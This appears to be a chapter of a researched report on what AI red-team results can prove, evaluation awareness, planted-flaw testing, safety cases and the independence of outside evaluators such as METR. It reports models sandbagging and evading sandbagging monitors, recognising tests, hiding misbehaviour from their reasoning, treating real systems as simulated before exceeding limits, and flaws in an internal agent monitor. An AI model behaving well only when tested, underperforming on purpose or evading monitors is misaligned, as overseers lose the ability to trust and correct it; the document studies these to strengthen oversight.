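Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, uses this arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend clean results against people who dismiss them. Kaur considers a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, used to judge whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result is about 14 times as probable at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. Even a single failure would favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

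A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer failures. If the question is whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, and a single failure would favour the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. A test of this size can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes people worry about. By Kaur's calculation, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

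### Why testing alone cannot certify the most critical systems

Engineers reached this limit long before language models. Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that rate corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The requirement therefore isn't absurd, but it is hard to show that a system meets it.

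Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. The chance that the program then runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first watch it run for a billion, or about 114,000 years. An observer with strong prior beliefs needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the program will probably run for a million must have believed roughly that before testing.

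Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by estimating how long a tester would wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the wait is over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it could be. If the vendor changes the agent after 300 clean patient-nights, the hospital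 can't simply add the next 300 to the first 300.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 months of testing. The hospital's agent is similarly slow. It makes one set of decisions per patient per night, and the hospital can replay a year of records in much less than a year. But scoring would limit the speed of testing, because a pharmacist can't judge a proposal in a tenth of a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also found at least one meaningful case in which engineers can quantify software reliability, but expected this to be impractical in others.

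Many uses of AI don't need to meet aviation's standard. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately reliable robot could reduce the risk. The same may be true of prescribing, where a few thousand well-chosen cases could show that the agent does better than tired doctors. But no feasible number of trials without a failure could show that a model will never help anyone make a weapon.

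### When the assumptions fail

The bound applies to accidents but not to sabotage, because it assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and attackers don't pick their inputs at random. Suppose one record in 100,000 has a combination of details that makes the agent propose a fatal dose. A random test of 30,000 records has a 74% chance of missing it, but an employee who discovers the combination can write it into a record every night.

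The red team's own attempts aren't random or independent either, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because all hundred depend on the same starting idea. If the hospital's explorers make 2,000 runs in ten days and find nothing, they can't claim a failure rate below 0.15%, because they have carried out only one search. A second trial would mean starting again with different testers.

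The way a system is used also changes after release. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. The comparison shows that a clean result on the test prompts is weak evidence about ordinary use. It doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, because most of those users were not attackers.

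Weak elicitation can hide an ability altogether. On ARC-AGI-3, a team with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated OpenAI's models. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to evade monitors built to detect sandbagging, though this isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

### Can models tell that they are being tested?

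Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a red team's null result doesn't show that it will behave well in a hospital.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models for *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The score, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three big American companies did better than its predecessors.

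These scores probably overstate how well models recognize tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic. Style also mattered, since every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, whoever the user was. However, other methods support the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activations (the numbers a model computes while processing text) separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability grows with model size.

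How often models think about being tested without a prompt to do so is less clear:

| Model | Sign of awareness | How often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Wrote that it was in an alignment test | 14% of samples |
| GPT-5.5, a version from before release | Same | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Wrote that it was being evaluated | 41% to 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal activations suggested it | About 29% of transcripts |

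The OpenAI figures all come from Apollo Research, two of them through the news site Forkast. They don't rise steadily, and they are only roughly comparable because the tests differed. The figure for Claude comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a chapter of the unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card. In 6.5% of that model's turns, the activations suggested an awareness of being evaluated that the model did not express, while in 0.8% only the text suggested it. Reading a model's reasoning therefore misses many cases.

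A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals of this awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour shifted, which is good evidence of cause and effect. Correlations are less reliable evidence. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often when it mentioned being tested, but this was because some test environments produced more awareness and less deception than others. Within a single environment there was no consistent link, and Apollo Research withdrew its earlier view that the correlation was clear evidence.

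Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, makes a similar objection to Astra's clean record with the planted target.

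A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also weaken the evidence from failures. In the UK institute's exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only when it correctly believes they are fake, the 60 violations are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. That isn't very reassuring, because in earlier security incidents models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

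How much evaluation awareness weakens a null result depends on the kind of failure being tested. It weakens tests of deliberate misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, the most, because a model inclined to misbehave would have a reason to wait until it was no longer being tested. It can also spoil tests of dangerous abilities if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. It matters much less for ordinary mistakes. If an agent hasn't learned how failing kidneys affect a drug dose, recognising a test won't supply that knowledge, although the agent might check its work more carefully.

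### Planted flaws

A red team that finds nothing can show how well it detects flaws by searching for ones someone else has planted. For example, an engineer could make ten altered copies of the hospital's agent, each with one hidden fault. One copy might ignore kidney results when the patient's weight is in pounds. The engineer mixes them with unaltered copies, and the red team attacks them all without knowing which is which. If the team finds eight of the ten faults, its detection rate is about 80%, though with so few faults the 95% interval runs from 49% to 94%.

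Kaur recommends a version of this for language models, in which testers try their methods on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

With a detection rate, it is possible to calculate how far a null result should shift belief. Let d be the chance that the team finds a serious fault if there is one, and assume that it never reports a fault that isn't there. Then

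P(fault, given that the team found nothing) = prior × (1 − d) / [prior × (1 − d) + (1 − prior)]

Suppose the chief pharmacist begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent has a serious fault:

| Search that found nothing | Detection rate (d) | Chance of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A weak team | 10% | 47% |
| A strong team | 80% | 17% |
| The same strong team, but the agent recognises half of the tests and hides the fault | 40% | 38% |
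| Two strong teams working independently | 96% | 4% |

A null result from a strong team that has documented its work should count as evidence, even though it isn't proof. The pharmacist in this example should lower the estimated chance of a flaw from 50% to about 17%, or to between 5% and 34% after allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate. The weak team's null result hardly changes the estimate, however long its report.

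The detection rate is easy to overestimate. An engineer's planted faults may be simpler than the ones that training produces by accident. If a model hides its real faults during tests, testers can find every planted fault and still miss the real ones. The 4% for two teams is also optimistic, because a fault that one good team misses is probably hard to find, so the other team is likely to miss it too.

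A red team that finds something wrong with every system is no better. Suppose a team reports a serious failure in 90% of unsafe systems but also in 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge is too strict. If a system has a 50% chance of being unsafe before the test, a finding of nothing lowers that chance only to 40%. If the team reported failures in just 10% of acceptable systems, the chance would fall to 10%. Kaur concludes that an attack success rate is the wrong measure of a red team because it leaves out how the team performs on systems that are safe enough.

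### Search effort and deeper access

Readers can't do any of these calculations without a record of the search. Kaur asks evaluators to state what they count as one trial, how many independent trials they ran, how many failed, the highest failure rate they can't rule out, and how their method did against a reference model. Most of this takes no extra work to report. Yet in nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

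Evaluators can also limit their conclusions to what their search supports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. This modest claim is easier to defend than a claim that the model doesn't scheme.

More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's replay of employees' coding tasks used real conversations, with another model simulating the replies from software tools. When OpenAI asked a model to pick out the real version of each task, the model chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still sometimes mentioned being tested.

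Testers with deeper access to a model can read its reasoning or examine its activations. They could then suppress the signals that the model is aware of being tested and run the test again. If the model still behaves well, the null result deserves more weight, and if its behaviour gets worse, the original result was misleading. Reading the reasoning alone is becoming less reliable, since OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than that of earlier models.

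### Safety cases

No single test can support a strong safety claim, so many researchers want developers to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as a structured argument for why a system's risk is acceptably low. Safety cases come from older safety engineering. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, a useful claim must state explicitly what it covers.

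The hospital's claim might be that the agent can propose changes on two wards for three months without putting patients at more risk than they face now. Its safety case could look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals are rare. | No failures in 300 random patient-nights | The rate could still be 1%, and new patients may differ. |
| A saboteur would have difficulty causing one. | A red team that had found eight of ten planted faults found no real ones. | Real faults may be harder to find. |
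| Doctors stop most dangerous proposals. | Doctors rejected 12 of 20 planted proposals. | They may become less careful after a month of good proposals. |
| The ordering software blocks extreme doses. | Tests of its limits | A normal dose can be fatal for a patient with failing kidneys. |

If at most 1% of patient-nights produce a dangerous proposal, doctors miss 40% of those, and the software blocks half of the rest, then at most 0.2% of patient-nights end in a dangerous order. This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. An error too subtle for the agent to catch may well get past a doctor too and fall within the software's limits,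 so the true figure could be closer to 1% than to 0.2%.

Littlewood and Strigini also doubted that combining evidence helps much. They considered a development method that has produced a good system in each of n projects. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that the next system will also be good is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only about 86% after five successes. Adding a long failure-free test to such a record increases confidence, but not dramatically.

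Doubt about whether a safety case is sound can add more to the estimated risk than the failure rate it supports. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safety case is sound, and a sound case would mean a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If we assume the worst, that the system always fails when the case is unsound, the chance of failure on the next patient is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, and nearly all of that comes from the expert's doubt. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that such uncertainty is inevitable and that expert judgement will probably always play a part in these arguments. A safety case at least makes that judgement visible, so that another expert can dispute it.

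New evidence can also undermine a case that once looked sound. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "very low", but raised the rating to "low" in 2026 after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. The hospital can prepare by deciding beforehand what evidence would overturn its own case. For instance, it could commit to suspending the agent the first time a dangerous order gets past both the doctor and the ordering software, however many clean trials came before.

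## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

The hospital can hire its own red team to attack the prescription agent, but not to examine the language model inside it. Only the model's developer can let outsiders see an unreleased version, the model's full reasoning, or the records of how staff decided it was safe to sell. The hospital relies for these on third-party evaluators that the developer has let in, and on what those evaluators are free to publish.

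An outside evaluator can be independent of an AI company in some ways but not others. It might take no money from the company but need the company's permission to run any test, or be free to publish a harsh conclusion but not the evidence for it.

### From contract to publication

Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, assessed how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). Under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR set the model a few tasks, including an open-ended research project with a written report. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

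METR wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR discloses this at the top of its own copy, but a reader can't tell whether any edits corrected a factual error or softened a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. One way to do that would be to print the company's objections next to the evaluator's text instead of working them into it.

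According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that give evaluators access to non-public information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Few outsiders see the terms of these contracts. The developer also chooses the evaluator, so it can avoid one that was difficult in an earlier assessment.

Evaluators' funding varies. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies or from donors who work at the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. Other evaluators work for a fee, such as the firms Anthropic hired to attack Claude Fable 5.1. Paid evaluators have an obvious reason to please their clients, and unpaid ones have a weaker reason to please the companies they assess,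 because without access they have little to evaluate.

An evaluator can report bad findings, but unless a regulator steps in, the developer decides whether to delay the release, repair the model or carry on. The evaluator's main sanction is then public criticism. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from AI-driven research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

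### What an evaluator can see

Evaluators distinguish four kinds of access. For the hospital's agent, they would look like this:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it could reveal about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read the outputs | It proposes a double dose when a weight is in pounds. |
| Grey-box | Also see or change some of the internals, such as the model's reasoning or its safety filters | It noticed the unit and ignored it. |
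| White-box | Examine the weights and activations, and retrain the model | It behaves differently when its activations suggest that it is being tested. |
| Organisational | Read internal documents and data, and interview staff | The vendor heard about the fault in March and shipped the agent in April. |

Evaluators don't all gain these kinds of access in the same order. METR's ten-day test of Mythos 5.1 combined grey-box access with a small amount of organisational access. An evaluator with the full weights but no contact with staff could learn a great deal about the model but nothing about whether the company follows its own safety policy.

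More access also changes which claims an evaluator can check. A tester with black-box access can find a dangerous failure but can rarely conclude that there is none, because they can't easily find out whether the model recognised the test. Claims about the company, such as that it monitors its internal agents, can't be checked from outside.

### What companies promised in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. These embedded evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess both how models are trained and the finished product, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Satya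 Nadella posted messages that evaluators took as support for the idea.

Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is much weaker than a promise to give evaluators employee-like access, and a company could arguably fulfill it with a ten-day test.

Anthropic has started to carry out its own commitment:

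| What Anthropic said it would do | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | A METR team had begun work by 15 October. |
| Use several organisations | It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. |
| Let evaluators publish | METR published two reports on 5 November, one of them heavily redacted. |
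| Let evaluators monitor measures such as how it divides its computing power | It published its own figures, but dropped a check that METR had planned. |
| Build capacity with Accenture | Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR team. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). News reports disagreed about how free they were. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, while EconoTimes stressed that the company could require redactions. Both were right, and METR's November report showed how much difference the power to require redactions makes.

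Accenture is a less obvious choice of independent evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to want its clients to trust AI. Anthropic presents this deployment experience as an advantage, and it may well be one, since Accenture knows how customers use these models. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

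### The conditions evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter about what such arrangements should contain. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several people who run evaluation organisations. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
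2. **Several viewpoints.** Each company embeds more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
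4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company can't punish unflattering findings with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk staff see, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data, and can talk to employees one to one.

The signatories want conditions like these written into standards and enforced. They point to AEF-1, a standard set of terms for third-party evaluations, and cite work by METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce as early examples of its use. Such a standard helps mainly in negotiation. If only one evaluator asks for editorial control, it can look difficult, and the company can hire a more accommodating competitor. If all competent evaluators insist on the same terms, the company can't get easier ones by hiring another of them. However, AEF-1 binds only those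 who adopt it.

The first condition would be hard for Accenture to meet if its other business with Anthropic is significant. None of the five conditions would let evaluators delay a release or oblige a company to respond to their findings. The signatories say their list is not comprehensive, and that embedded evaluators should add to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not replace them.

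### Four levels of assurance

The statement "a third party evaluated this model" in a system card could refer to a questionnaire or to months of work on site. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best practice of January 2026, as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. Auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions apply mainly to a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. It also covers the company as a whole, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, which can still do harm. Brundage and colleagues set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

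AAL-3 and AAL-4 require still less trust in the company, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would matter to their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's agent gives an auditor 500 records of its past decisions. To rule out deception, the auditor would need evidence from outside those records that the vendor had not removed the embarrassing ones, that all 500 came from the version on sale, and that no other version was running somewhere else.

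Many of the people who wrote this proposal work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles better than most, but they also stand to gain if audits become normal. The levels don't depend on anyone's motives, and a developer could adopt them now by stating the level next to each outside evaluation result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

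METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is its most ambitious work inside a company so far. It examines how much faster AI is making the development of AI. This matters for safety because faster progress would leave developers less time to test each model before the next one arrives.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free computing credit. About nine of the eleven weeks came before the October announcement, so this was only partly a trial of embedded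 evaluation.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
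| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement substantially uncertain.

A careful reader with only the public numbers would be unsure whether the acceleration was large. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

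This is much better than silent editing, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. But a right to redact anything non-public is broader than the Forum's third condition allows. Under the tiers that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers, the result would support a strong claim with stated qualifications, since qualified outsiders saw the evidence in confidence. The result would be stronger if a second team had seen the same evidence, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and another group might have reached a different figure.

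Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this split. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes the split as one of three measures that the public should be able to track, and says outside evaluators will monitor it. Until they do, Anthropic's figures on the split are unaudited.

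In the same engagement, METR checked a report that Anthropic had already published, and could also read the private version. The public version, from August, said that AI sped up Anthropic's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

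The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading, and nobody outside the company could have known that without seeing the private text. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that outside review may have had some influence, though Anthropic had the same data and could have reached the decision on its own.

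The correction came at least two months after the August report, and METR's criticism came about as long after the February report. A hospital relying on either report would have had no correction to consult in the meantime.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

One case can't show how companies usually respond. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the broadest attempt to find out. Casper, Singh and two colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them. They then narrowed these down:

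- 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.
- 25 of the 179 (14%) had a specific and proportionate public response from the company. The other 154 (86%) did not.

A company's response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and credited the finding. Governments did little better, as the researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

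The 86% figure for serious findings counts any faults that companies repaired quietly, or without naming the evaluator, together with those they ignored. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response, and their figures support this well. Casper has a known position on oversight, having also signed the Forum's letter and contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, but other people can check the study's count because it uses public documents.

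Silent repairs are still a problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model. The hospital can't tell whether a fault has been fixed, and neither can the evaluator unless the company lets it test again. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the live system, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. The hospital's protocol includes a retest after every fix, and an evaluator's contract could do the same at little cost.

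### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges suggests that by that standard METR would probably have to withdraw. METR also disclosed in its November report that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

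METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not captured it. It has publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports, and its conclusion about acceleration was not what its staff had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But we can't tell from the published criticisms what friends might have left unsaid. Social ties are more likely to affect how charitably someone reads ambiguous evidence than to make them hide a clear result, and much of the evidence in this case was ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, which would reduce the influence of job offers but not of friendships.

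The complaint about staffing is hard to dismiss, because studying one question at one company took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Six people can't also verify the company's security, follow each new model through training and investigate incidents. Anthropic's plan to use several organisations addresses this if the additional ones are competent and independent. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

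Gyges makes its strongest argument about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator in that position might soften its criticism in the hope of keeping its access, which also benefits the public. Legal rights of access, like those the European Commission now has, remove this pressure for regulators but not for private evaluators.

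Without the arrangement, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the private and public versions of the August report differed, so Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The danger is that governments or customers treat a voluntary arrangement as supervision and stop asking for real supervision.

### Why companies limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, make the methods more robust and add expertise that a company lacks. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the company. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors and because it is commercially sensitive.

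Security is a serious concern because an evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them, and thieves will try the least protected copy. METR (2026) reported two incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an opening METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

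These incidents are a good reason to keep sensitive material on the company's premises, but a weak reason to stop evaluators from seeing it there. An evaluator who works in the company's office on a company laptop adds little more risk than another employee would. Brundage and colleagues suggest further precautions, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise data too sensitive to share directly.

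In November, Anthropic defended the redactions in the published report, saying they were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. If rapid progress is dangerous, it makes sense to withhold what works from competitors. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider who can't see the material can't judge which purpose a given deletion served. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

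Evaluators disagree about how much secrecy is tolerable. Brundage and colleagues think that many details are legitimately confidential, and that expert auditors can review them in private and publish conclusions that others can trust, as financial auditors do. Cotra, who works at METR, disagreed in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), six weeks before METR had to ask readers to trust its judgement. Cotra thinks it is too early to rely on private review, because companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

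Cotra's objection is persuasive for questions like the one METR studied. A financial auditor applies accounting rules that other accountants know, so a short opinion conveys a lot. When METR writes that progress has roughly doubled, it isn't applying an agreed rule, and other researchers can improve on its method only if they can see what went into it. Confidential review works better for narrow factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it describes or restricted access to a model's weights. An auditor can answer those yes or no without publishing the underlying records.

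A time limit would reduce the conflict over the rest. Details of a training method may be very valuable to a competitor when a company first discovers it, but much less so a year later, when the competitor has probably found something similar. The Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for a limited period. If Anthropic agreed to release the missing evidence after, say, twelve months, other researchers could check whether METR had read it correctly, and METR would know in advance to expect that check.

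## How has contracted oversight failed in other industries?

METR could study Anthropic from the inside only because Anthropic allowed it, on terms the two had agreed. Aviation, medicine, defence and finance have relied on such arrangements for decades, and a few ended in disaster. Inquiries and courts then worked out what the checkers had agreed to do, what they saw and why they didn't prevent the harm. Those findings are far more detailed than anything published about an AI evaluator.

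### Delegation, hired checkers and state inspection

People use "independent oversight" for at least three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What it would mean for the hospital's agent | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated self-certification | The company's own employees, on behalf of a regulator | A regulator lets the vendor's engineers approve the agent | Boeing 737 MAX |
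| Hired checker | An outside organisation under contract to the company or its customer | The vendor or the hospital pays a red team | Nimrod, PIP, Enron |
| State inspection | Public officials with legal powers | A government laboratory tests the agent | A British abattoir |

Strictly speaking, only hired checkers provide contracted oversight. Delegation is worth comparing because its checkers work for the company full time, which makes the same conflict of interest stronger.

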